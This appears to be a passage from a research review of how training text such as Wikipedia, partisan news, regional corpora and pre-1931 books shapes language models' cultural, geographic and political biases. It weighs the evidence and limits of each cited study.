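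A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed all of this. The effect also depended on the classifier. For headlines about freedom, the gap was about a third as large with the most accurate kind of classifier as with the simplest.

Yang and Roberts admit that they cannot isolate the effect of censorship, because the encyclopedias also differ in size, subject matter and editors, and censorship itself affects who becomes an editor. The experiment does show that the choice of encyclopedia changed the associations, which in turn changed the labels.

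### Partisan news and forums

Researchers can put political questions to a language model, which they can't do with embeddings. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) used continued pretraining, a method that researchers have since applied to Chinese state news. They put together six collections of similar size, three of news (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning) and three from Reddit forums (left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning). They removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, so that they could study the effect of respectable but partisan text. Then they trained separate copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each collection.

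The researchers measured the result with the political compass, an online quiz with 62 statements such as "Mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers." It gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Because RoBERTa can fill a gap in a sentence but can't hold a conversation, the researchers gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement". They then compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "support" with those of words like "disagree" and "oppose".

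Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. The most dramatic shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by only 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, on a 20-point scale, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. Feng and colleagues call most of the shifts small and suspect that a finished model's leanings are hard to alter. Even when they trained RoBERTa for longer and on more partisan text, it did not approach either end of the scale.

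The quiz scores could exaggerate even these shifts, because a slight change in RoBERTa's probabilities can turn a recorded "agree" into a "disagree". The quiz also has vague statements and mostly covers Western controversies.

The researchers then trained the original RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for each. Overall scores for hate speech were almost identical, but scores for individual target groups differed. For hate speech against Black people, the two left-leaning versions scored about 90 and the two right-leaning ones 88 to 89. For hate speech against white people, the left-leaning versions scored 85 to 86 and the right-leaning ones 86 to 87. The two right-leaning versions diverged on hate speech against men, where the one trained on news scored best of the four and the one trained on Reddit scored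 worst.

When tested on misinformation, the left-leaning versions caught more false claims from right-leaning outlets and missed more from left-leaning ones, while the right-leaning versions did the opposite. For example, both left-leaning versions classified a false statement by Senator Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, Michigan, as true, while both right-leaning versions classified it as false. The results were reversed for a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime.

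This is fairly direct evidence that slanted text can slant a model. But none of the six collections came from Wikipedia, which is much less slanted than a partisan forum. Forums with different politics may also differ in subject matter and style, which could explain some of the change in the quiz answers.

### 125 edits about animal welfare

The group Pro-Animal Wikipedians adds sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines 125 of these edits on 115 pages. The edits follow Wikipedia's rules, so they are a realistic example of how committed volunteers change what an encyclopedia emphasises. Gnauck belongs to the group, and the paper presents Wikipedia editing as a cheap way for campaigners to influence AI.

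The researchers ran three tests on small models from Meta's Llama family. They wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a restaurant's chicken welfare policy is, and 90 questions on other topics about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has.

The first test used TrackStar on a model with 8 billion parameters. Training on a document or a question would push the model's parameters in a certain direction, and TrackStar ranks a document highly for a question if their directions are similar. The researchers compared 36 animal welfare sections with 36 other sections from the same articles. For the animal welfare questions, the animal welfare sections made up 68% of the top five documents, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the other questions, they made up 51.7%, about what chance would produce.

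This result is weak by itself because a question about hens resembles a section about hens, and a simple search for shared words might have separated the sections just as well. The experiment also didn't involve training the model on the edits to see what changed.

In the second test, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 sections from the edits and 118 random passages from other Wikipedia articles. They used a method called MAGIC to estimate how much worse the model would have predicted each question if a given document had been left out of training. They did this five times, with the documents in a different order each time. In every run, the ten most influential documents for the animal welfare questions all came from the edits. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten did. Edits with concrete details, such as a supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs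 from caged hens by 2027, had more influence than brief statements of a politician's position.

The random passages were about unrelated subjects, so almost any text on animal welfare would probably have beaten them. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need animal welfare text by other people to test whether the group's own framing matters.

The third test measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the model's average error per token, the same error that pretraining reduces. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 8%, its average error is about 2.5 and its perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.08, or 12.5. This is as uncertain as choosing at random among 12.5 equally likely tokens.

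The researchers trained one copy of the small model on the edits and another on the random passages. Training on the edits lowered the model's perplexity on the animal welfare text by 29%, from 11.9 to 8.4. That was also 32% lower than the 12.4 of the copy trained on random passages. On the random passages, the copy trained on them had the lower perplexity, at 11.4 compared with 16.1 for the copy trained on the edits.

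In the study's abstract, the researchers call this text "held-out", meaning that the model had not trained on it. But in the methods section, they describe testing both copies on the same two sets used for training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from memorising particular passages.

All three tests show only that a model trained on text about animal welfare gets better at predicting such text. They do not show that it becomes more sympathetic to animals or gives different advice about what to eat, and Brazilek and colleagues say they did not measure what a chatbot says in conversation. A model can learn to predict a campaigner's sentences well without expressing the same views when a user asks for its opinion. For example, training on speeches from both sides of a debate would make a model better at predicting both.

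Brazilek and colleagues nevertheless extrapolate from their small model to conclude that the edits have already shaped leading commercial models. They compare the roughly 1 trillion tokens used to train the small model with 15 trillion for a leading one, and assume that developers give Wikipedia three times its natural weight and train on everything three times. They estimate that a document's influence would be only about 1.7 times weaker in the leading model (15 ÷ (3 × 3)), or two to five times weaker after allowing for other factors.

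The calculation does not account for how concentrated the edits were in the experiment, where they made up half of the documents in the second test and all of the extra training in the third. If the 118 sections average 200 tokens each, they contain about 24,000 tokens. Even repeated nine times, they would make up only one in every 70 million tokens for a model trained on 15 trillion. Not all developers give Wikipedia extra weight, either. Olmo 3's developers did not in the main stage of pretraining.

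They also argue that news and press releases repeat the same facts, which would reinforce the edits. But if so, a model could learn the facts from those sources without the edits, and the edits would explain less of what it learned. The extrapolation is most plausible for details that few other pages mention, such as a regional supermarket's policy on eggs.

### Taking Wikipedia or a continent away

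A more direct way to test a source is to leave it out. *PashtoCorp* (2026) describes a large collection of text in Pashto, a language spoken in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Wikipedia supplies only 0.7% of the documents. The researchers briefly trained an existing multilingual model further on the collection, leaving out a different source each time. They then scored how well it recognised names of people, places and organisations, counting both missed names and false alarms. The score fell from about 20% with every source included to 10.3% without Wikipedia.

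Leaving out web pages, about half of the documents, raised perplexity on Pashto text from 6.06 to 6.58. In this case, Wikipedia mattered most for names, while the web mattered most for the language in general.

The fall in the name score suggests that a tiny source can matter a great deal when little else covers a subject, but the evidence is tentative because the researchers trained for only 400 steps and all the name scores were low. The test also probably uses WikiANN, a collection of labelled names from Wikipedia, which would give a model trained on Wikipedia an advantage.

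In *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch so that earlier training could not affect the results. The models shared one small design, IndoBERT, and were trained on three kinds of Indonesian text: Common Crawl pages, Wikipedia, and articles from the news site Liputan6. Each model was tested on 544 pairs of sentences that differ only in a word or phrase. One pair describes Sundanese people, Indonesia's second-largest ethnic group, as either friendly or stiff in everyday life. Five Indonesian speakers checked that the pairs reflect stereotypes people recognise. The score is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence has the lower perplexity, so a model with no preference would score 0.5.

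The Common Crawl model scored 0.585, the Wikipedia model 0.555 and the news model 0.546. Hanif and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia and news contain fewer stereotypes because people review them before or after publication. If so, replacing Wikipedia with more web pages could make a model's stereotyping worse.

The difference is small, however. The Common Crawl model preferred the stereotype in about 318 of the 544 pairs, and the Wikipedia model in about 302. With so few pairs, a score could easily be two percentage points too high or too low by chance, and the researchers trained only one model on each kind of text. These are also stereotypes that Indonesians hold about one another, so the result doesn't show whether Wikipedia makes a model more or less centred on the West.

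Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested the effect of geographic coverage by training 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on English-language news from Africa, America, Asia and Europe. Some models learned from all four continents and others from only three. Leaving out any one continent raised perplexity on news from that continent and on a mixture of news from all four. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the missing continent is a better explanation for the rise than a smaller corpus.

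Leaving out American newspapers did the least harm. When Mukherjee and colleagues grouped test articles by similarity, the American ones were spread across the groups, mixed with articles from elsewhere. Perhaps newspapers everywhere write about the United States, so a model can learn about it without American newspapers. African articles shared relatively few names with articles from other continents, so news from elsewhere is a poor substitute for African news.

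If this pattern holds for web text in general, thin coverage of Africa does more damage than equally thin coverage of America would. However, the experiment used only English text, its "Europe" covers only Britain and Ireland, and higher perplexity on Kenyan news does not mean that a model portrays Kenyans negatively.

### Adding regional text

If missing text causes gaps in a model's knowledge, adding that text should help. In the best early test, *BertaQA*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2024) in the Basque Country compiled 4,756 trivia questions, some about Basque culture and some about general subjects. One Basque question asks where Julian Retegi, a champion of the local ball game pelota, was born. Each question has three options, so guessing would score 33%. They tested Meta's Llama 2 models and versions with continued pretraining on Basque text, mostly from news and other websites.

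| Llama 2 model | Basque questions, before and after (%) | General questions, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 41.5 → 47.7 | 64.3 → 53.3 |
| 13 billion parameters | 43.6 → 56.6 | 70.4 → 67.5 |
| 70 billion parameters | 49.2 → 62.6 | 77.7 → 73.6 |

All of these questions were in English and the extra training text was in Basque, so the models had learned facts in one language and used them in another. Etxaniz and colleagues point out that the Basque Wikipedia, though far smaller than the English one, often has fuller articles on Basque traditions, literature and music. A developer who filters out every language except English loses that material for English-speaking users too.

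The extra training also made the models worse at general questions. The smallest model lost 11 points on these and gained only 6 on Basque questions. Training on new text adjusts the same parameters that hold the old knowledge. Larger models lost less, and developers could probably reduce the loss by mixing general text into the extra training.

Regional text can also bring regional prejudices. Hanif and colleagues tested existing models and found that versions adapted to Southeast Asia favoured local stereotypes more often than the models they came from. The largest average increase was 6.11 percentage points, for the model Sailor2. The researchers also trained small models of their own, and adding Javanese and Sundanese text to the training data raised the stereotype scores in most cases.

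This may be partly because a model has to have learned a stereotype before it can favour it. Olmo 3, whose developers removed pages in every language but English, favoured the stereotype in only 52% of the Indonesian pairs, compared with 69% for Sailor2. Olmo 3 probably scores close to 50% because it has learned little Indonesian, so a low score isn't good evidence of fairness. A better test would also measure comprehension of the sentences.

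Having the right text in the corpus isn't always enough. A model asked when the school year starts may answer September, which is right for the United States but wrong for Australia, even if the corpus included plenty of Australian text. Mukherjee and colleagues put each article's web address, country and continent at the top during training. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures, and named a different country each time.

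A model succeeds on the test when it favours the right answer for both countries in a pair. At 3 billion parameters, a model trained without the labels succeeded on 21.4% of the pairs and one trained with them on 24.1%. At 1 billion parameters, the figures were 6.0% and 7.8%. These gains are modest, but the labels are easy to add, because crawlers already record the address, which alone gave almost the full improvement in perplexity. The labels could not replace missing text, and a model with no African news in its corpus did worse on African news with or without them.

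### Models that know only the past

Some researchers have replaced the whole corpus with old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. The developers have also released a modern twin, with the same design and amount of training computation, for "controlled comparisons between vintage and modern models" (talkie-lm, *talkie 13b*). Researchers can ask both models the same question and attribute any systematic difference to the training text.

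Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. They then measured how well it predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It did worse on events after its cutoff date, while a modern Llama model did about equally well on events from all periods.

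Models trained on old text can also learn its prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one imitated a population study with made-up figures, claiming that a province had 82,000 Jews in total and 700,000 foreign Jews. When given a neutral opening for a news item, the larger model wrote a birth notice that did not mention ethnicity.

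The researchers stress that they have very few samples and that their prompt raised the subject. Still, a prejudice from the training text may be absent from most of a model's output but appear as soon as someone mentions the group concerned. A test that uses only neutral prompts could miss it.

Keeping a corpus to one period is difficult. Scanned books contain modern library stamps and catalogue notes. Luo and colleagues report that talkie could name the American president of 1936, which its training text should not have revealed. Post-training is another source of contamination, because developers usually get example answers or ratings from modern people or chatbots. Luo and colleagues required almost every word of TypewriterLM's example answers to come from a passage written before 1914, but a modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the first thousand questions, which people then checked. Developers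 who try to give an assistant a regional outlook face the same difficulty. If they trained a base model mostly on Kenyan text and then used an American chatbot to teach it how to answer, the model could lose some of its Kenyan outlook.

Period models show most clearly that a model's outlook can come from its training text. They are less useful for judging Wikipedia's influence, because building one means replacing the whole corpus rather than a small part of it.

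### What small models and continued training leave open

Continued pretraining can overstate or understate a text's influence. It may overstate it because the model trains on that text last and in a concentrated dose.

Further training may also understate the influence of the text, because the model starts with everything it learned before. This may be why most of the shifts that Feng and colleagues produced were small. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tested whether further training could make a modern model write like people of an earlier period. The results fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from real historical text. The researchers tentatively conclude that a model may have to learn from period text from the start. If so, a model trained entirely on text centred on the West may also have a deeper bias than a few weeks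 of extra training can produce or remove.

Training from scratch avoids both problems, but so far it has mostly been done at small scale. Larger models memorize more individual documents, so a rare source might influence them more than it does a small model. They are also trained on far more text, which could reduce that source's influence. Experiments on small models can show that an effect exists and its direction, but not which of these factors matters more. Training a series of models of increasing size can show whether the effect grows. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the benefit of location labels grew from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, but we can't infer from this what happens at several hundred billion.

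Most of these studies also measured perplexity, quiz answers or classifier labels in models without a commercial assistant's post-training. To test whether Wikipedia's slant changes what a chatbot tells its users, researchers would have to train a large model twice, with and without Wikipedia, give both versions the same post-training, and compare their answers. None of the experiments above did this. The corpus without Wikipedia would also have to exclude the rewritten articles and practice questions that developers generate from it, or much of its content would remain. The test questions would need to cover obscure subjects and smaller languages, where Wikipedia probably has the most influence.

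## Tracing model answers back to known training text

Researchers can compare a finished model's answers with its training text, which takes much less computing power than training new models. They measure the same pattern in both and check how closely the results match. If the training text is secret, they have to use similar text instead.

### Arab and Western items in Arabic sentences

*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 models on Arabic text. The title refers to a prompt about going for a drink after Islamic prayers. Models completed it with alcohol, but people in Arab countries who say this usually mean coffee or tea.

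The researchers collected 20,368 items of eight kinds, including first names, dishes, drinks, cities and sports clubs, and sorted them into Arab and Western (European or North American) ones. They then took 628 Twitter posts and replaced the item mentioned in each with a blank for a model to fill. In 250 of these prompts, the rest of the post makes clear that the item should be Arab. In one, for example, the writer praises their own Arab cooking and adds "today I made", followed by the blank. The other 378 prompts would suit an item from any culture.

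To score a model, the researchers pair every Arab item in a sample with every Western one and compare the probabilities the model gives them as fillings for the blank. The Cultural Bias Score is the share of pairs in which the Western item is more probable:

Cultural Bias Score = pairs in which P(Western item) > P(Arab item) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a model gives two Arab dishes probabilities of 0.4% and 0.1%, and two Western dishes 0.3% and 0.05%. The Western dish is more probable in only one of the four possible pairs (0.3% against 0.1%), so the score is 25%. With 50 items from each culture, one prompt gives 2,500 pairs.

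On the prompts that called for an Arab item, a good model should score close to zero. Most models scored between 40% and 60%, about the same as on the neutral prompts. Choosing at random would give a score of 50%, so most of these scores are better evidence that the context had little effect on the models' choices than that the models favoured the West. Naous and colleagues, however, describe the scores as a preference for Western items.

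Models trained only on Arabic text also scored high, though most multilingual models did worse. Putting a few Arab examples before the prompt lowered most scores, but adding only the label "Arab" had little effect.

The researchers also asked models, in Arabic, for stories about characters with Arab or Western names. They ranked the adjectives in the stories by how much more likely each was to appear in one group than in the other. "Poor" was more typical of stories about Arab characters, and "wealthy" was more typical of stories about Western characters. Many of the Arab characters were born into "a poor and modest family". The researchers looked for stereotypes only among the 50 adjectives at each end of the ranking, so the results show the direction of the difference but not how much of a typical story it affects.

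### Which Arabic texts are the most Western-centred

To find a possible source, Naous and colleagues compared six collections of Arabic text that developers use for training: two of local news, one of international news, one of tweets, the Arabic part of Common Crawl, and Arabic Wikipedia. They built a 4-gram model from each collection, which counts how often each word follows each sequence of three words, and gave these models the same test as the language models. Because a 4-gram model only counts, its score directly reflects the text.

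Arabic Wikipedia had the highest score, followed by international news and Common Crawl. Local news and tweets had the lowest. The researchers attribute Wikipedia's score mainly to its many articles on Western subjects, and suspect that machine-translated pages explain part of Common Crawl's score. Consistent with the first explanation, their search for place names found Arabic labels in Wikidata for about 9,500 places in North America but only about 1,000 in the Arab world.

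The tweets had an advantage in this comparison because the prompts also came from Twitter and probably used similar phrases. But local newspapers scored low too, as the tweets did, and they are written in formal Arabic like Wikipedia. Style alone therefore can't explain Wikipedia's position.

This is the most direct evidence that Wikipedia can be more Western-centred than other text in the same language. It does not show that Wikipedia caused the models' scores, because the researchers did not train any of the 16 models with and without it. They also did not count how often Arab names appear near words for poverty in the six collections, so the source of the stories about poor Arabs remains unknown.

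The same weakness appears in other languages. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test in nine Asian languages with four newer models. On prompts that clearly called for an Asian item, the models still gave the Western one a higher probability in about 30% to 40% of pairs in most cases. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It may have learned from more text in these languages, but none of the four developers has published its training data. The researchers instead examined each model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers build tokenizers from the most common strings in a sample of text, so a tokenizer with many Korean tokens suggests a corpus with plenty of Korean. Models with better tokenizer coverage of a language's script tended to score better in that language.

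### When a dish is also an adjective

A model can do worse on Arab items even if its training text mentions them very often. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) expanded the Arabic collection to 58,086 items and added an English version of each. The researchers put the items into matching Arabic and English passages and asked models to pick out the dish, place or name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama.

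| Kind of item | Arab items, in Arabic | Western items, in Arabic | Arab items, in English | Western items, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Dishes | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

In Arabic, the model did much better on Western places, women's names and sports clubs than on Arab ones, but these gaps almost disappeared in English. Cultural Bias Scores were also lower in English for nearly every kind of item, falling to between 15% and 30% for names and places. This suggests that thin coverage of Arab life is not the only problem, because it would not explain why the model handles Arab items better in English.

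Naous and Xu counted how often the items appear in mC4, a public collection drawn from Common Crawl, to see how frequency affects accuracy. They used mC4 because the models' own training data is secret. As expected, models did badly on some items that appear fewer than ten times. They did best on items that appear between about 1,000 and 100,000 times, but accuracy fell for those that appear more than a million times, especially in Arabic.

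Many of these very common items are also ordinary words. "Makloube" is a rice dish, but the word also means "flipped" in Arabic. The name of a Western dish such as lasagna has only one meaning in Arabic because it is borrowed. For the most frequent Arab place names, the largest models got barely 70% right when the name had another meaning, while most models got close to 90% right when it did not. Accuracy was also near 90% for Western places written in Arabic.

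Other languages written in Arabic script cause similar confusion. The name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is spelled like the Persian word for "weight", so when a model is trained on both Arabic and Persian, the same letters often have that other meaning in its training text.

Tokenization makes this worse. A tokenizer tends to keep a very common string whole, so the place name and the ordinary word become the same token. Models did worse on names that formed one token than on names split into several. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which keep more words whole, did worse on one-token names than models with medium-sized vocabularies.

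The English scores are so close to 100% that they leave little room for a gap, which weakens the comparison between languages. The comparison of Arab place names with and without a second meaning is stronger evidence because it uses only Arabic. It suggests that adding more Arabic text would not solve the whole problem. However, Naous and Xu tested whether models recognise items and fit them to a context, and the second meaning of a dish's name does not explain why a model would write a story with a poor Arab hero.

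Gaps between countries do not always shrink in English. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested what models know about Nigeria, Britain and the United States. In English, accuracy was 30 points lower for Nigeria than for the other two countries, but in Yorùbá it was only 16 points lower. The gap was smaller in Yorùbá because the models did badly on all three countries, not because they knew more about Nigeria. They answered just 11.2% of the questions about Nigeria correctly in Yorùbá.

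### Countries missing from "I live in"

Recognising a place in a passage is easier than naming it unprompted. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) measured how likely ten English-language models were to continue "I live in" with each of 127 countries. The study used 955 versions of the prompt, including "She lives in" and "You are a citizen of", so that the result would not depend on one wording.

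They compared these probabilities with each country's share of the world's English speakers. They call it "erasure" when a country's share of speakers is more than three times the probability the model assigns to it. GPT-2, for example, assigned "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has nearly four times as many English speakers. Relative to the number of speakers, Canada's probability was about 35 times Pakistan's.

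All ten models erased Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini, while 105 of the countries were not erased by any model. Larger models did about as badly as smaller ones.

To measure how severe the erasure is, the researchers multiply each erased country's share of speakers by the natural logarithm of the ratio of that share to the model's probability for the country, then add up the results. A country with 10% of the speakers and a probability of 2% contributes 0.10 × ln(5), or 0.16. A score of zero means no country's probability falls short of its share of speakers by more than a factor of three.

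The researchers then counted country names in the Pile, the text used to train GPT-NeoX, one of the ten models. They counted a document more than once if it was repeated during training.

| Comparison | Erasure score |
|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX's probabilities, against shares of English speakers | 0.46 |
| Country mentions in the Pile, against shares of English speakers | 0.46 |
| GPT-NeoX's probabilities, against country mentions in the Pile | 0.08 |

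The model under-predicted countries by almost as much as its corpus under-represented them, and its probabilities were close to the corpus frequencies. We would expect this if pretraining makes a model's probabilities match its training text, although the software that chooses an answer could still increase the skew.

The result depends on the choice of English speakers as the standard. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) explains that if 10% of English speakers are Indian, the model should complete the sentence with India 10% of the time. That is a reasonable standard of fairness, but not necessarily of accuracy. Many English speakers in Uganda rarely write in English online, so a model that perfectly predicted who writes "I live in" on the web would still fail the test. The speaker counts also come from a Wikipedia list that lacks figures for much of central Africa, so the study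 may omit some of the countries that models underrepresent most.

Schwöbel and colleagues reduced the erasure without changing the corpus. They gave GPT-2 a little extra training that rewarded it for matching the shares of speakers, which cut its erasure score sharply and raised its perplexity on ordinary text by only about 5%. This training can make a model generate "I live in Uganda" more often, but it doesn't teach the model anything about Uganda.

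### What a neighbour eats and wears

Models also have trouble saying something specific about a country when a prompt names it. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo-7B, an early open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its published training corpus, Dolma. They gave the model prompts such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", and similar ones about clothing, for 110 nationalities and cultures. They collected 300 continuations per culture on each topic, which together mentioned 2,370 foods and 1,002 kinds of clothing.

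Their method, MEMOed, looks for evidence that the model memorised the link between an item and a culture. It has three steps:

1. Find the documents in Dolma that link the two. A document counts if the item and the culture appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, and it mentions that culture at least as often as all other cultures combined. If it mentions the culture less often than that, but at least half as often as the others combined, the item must appear within two sentences of it.
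2. Divide the number of these documents by the number of all documents that mention the item. If 1,000 documents mention biryani and 300 of them link it to India, India's score is 0.3.
3. Compare the scores of all the cultures for which the model produced the item. The link counts as memorised if one culture's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

A different rule applies to items that the model produced for five cultures or fewer, where the culture with the highest score counts if that score is above 1/110. (Items produced for six or seven cultures fall between the two rules. With so few scores, none can be 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so the method misses any memorised links among them.)

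By this test, the model had memorised a cultural link for 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes. But these items made up only about 4% of its food answers and under 1% of its clothing answers. Generic items such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts, which the model produced for at least half of the cultures, made up 79% of its food answers and 91% of its clothing answers.

Cultures that appear more often in Dolma had more memorised items. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Memorised items made up 42% of the answers about Mexican food and none of those about Trinidadian food. Only 45 of the 110 cultures had any memorised clothing. The model also attributed items from well-covered cultures to others, for example by describing Korean neighbours as wearing kimonos.

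Frequency also helps to explain the generic answers, since nearly all the generic clothes appear in Dolma at least a thousand times as often as the memorised ones. But a generic answer can be right. Someone from Ghana is probably wearing a shirt, and a model that put every Ghanaian in traditional dress would be less accurate and arguably more stereotyped. Li and colleagues accept that such answers may be correct, but object that they contain nothing distinctive about a culture.

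The label "memorised" is based on patterns in the corpus. The researchers did not remove the documents about biryani to see whether the model stopped mentioning it. They did compare the label with the views of people born in eight countries on which items were typical of their culture, and the two agreed fairly well. Some of the exceptions were sensible, such as business suits for Japan.

### Political lean in open training data

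Political slant is harder to trace than food, because researchers first have to decide what counts as slanted. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of the open models Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose models whose corpora do not overlap, so that shared datasets could not explain any similarity between them.

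They randomly sampled about 1.4 million English documents from six datasets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models, Qwen and Gemma, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and they used Gemma's label when the two models disagreed. "Neutral" included everything without a clear lean, from recipes to centrist editorials.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
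|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.3 |
| Ranked answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.5 |

All six datasets had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The post-training sets had less political content but were more lopsided.

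The labels contain errors. When the researchers tested the labelling on news articles that people had already rated, it correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which suggests that the table understates the left-leaning share. But neutral documents mislabelled as left-leaning could inflate that share, especially because Dolma 3 has a higher proportion of neutral documents than the test set. About 6% of its documents are partisan, compared with about three-fifths of the test articles. If the labelling wrongly marked just 1% of Dolma 3's neutral documents as left-leaning, those mistakes would account for about a quarter of the left-leaning total.

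As a separate check, Ceron and colleagues counted articles from left-leaning and right-leaning news sites, using existing ratings of the outlets instead of these labels. They again found more articles from the left in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb. The direction of the imbalance is therefore more certain than its size. None of these figures is specific to Wikipedia.

The researchers then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policies, including stronger environmental protection, a larger welfare state and tighter limits on migration. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled each political document as supporting or opposing each policy. A dataset's stance on a policy is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their total. For example, 300 supporting documents and 100 opposing ones give a stance of 200 ÷ 400, or 0.5.

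To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They put each statement to each model in six wordings, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning, and with 12 sets of instructions. They repeated every combination 30 times, for 2,160 answers per statement from each model. These variations guard against mistaking a tendency to agree with everything, or a reaction to a single word, for a political stance.

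The models' stances were very similar to those of their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation ranged from 0.66 for Pythia, which gave many unusable answers, to 0.96 for Olmo 3 after training on the example answers. Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same directions as the finished assistant, though less consistently, which suggests that its political lean did not begin in post-training. But *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven base models with their chat versions and reached the opposite conclusion about bias for or against particular countries.

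### Why a match is not a cause

The correlation of 0.88 rests on only eight policies. The stances of the four pretraining datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so Falcon 2 would probably match Olmo 3's corpus almost as well as its own. The match shows that the models' opinions resemble those in English web text, but it can't show which text they came from. Ceron and colleagues call their correlations "associative rather than causal".

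Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty. They searched open corpora for documents about each case and had a language model rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision. The answers of two assistants based on OLMo had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus used to train their base models. But the answers of GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed, also correlated significantly with Dolma and two other open corpora.

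GPT-4o's corpus may well contain similar web pages. Its post-training may also have pushed it towards opinions that happen to be common online. The same doubt applies to Rozado's comparison of Wikipedia's word embeddings with OpenAI's.

Another model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.53 with an open corpus similar to its own and 0.48 with the opinions of Democratic voters. With only 32 cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a model follows whichever source it correlates with most strongly.

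The training text and the model's answers may also resemble each other simply because both reflect the world. Schwöbel and colleagues allowed for this by using numbers of English speakers, but studies of political opinion have no such figure.

Showing that training text caused a model's behaviour requires a training experiment. *Rewriting History* (2025) edited the pretraining documents that contained a suspected pattern and found that the pattern was not the only cause of the behaviour.

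Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, combined tracing with an experiment in which they asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but OLMo 2's training corpus mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil only 67.3 million times. A model that picks the country mentioned more often will therefore get this question wrong.

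The researchers trained small models on ordinary text with a few example comparisons of country sizes added. Early in training, the models mostly picked the country they had seen mentioned more often. Next they tended to pick whichever country came first, or last, in the question. Finally they learned to compare the sizes. When the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early bias towards familiar countries was much weaker, and the models learned the right answers sooner. With ordinary text, the bias faded but never quite disappeared, and even late in training the models were more accurate when the right answer was also the country with more mentions.

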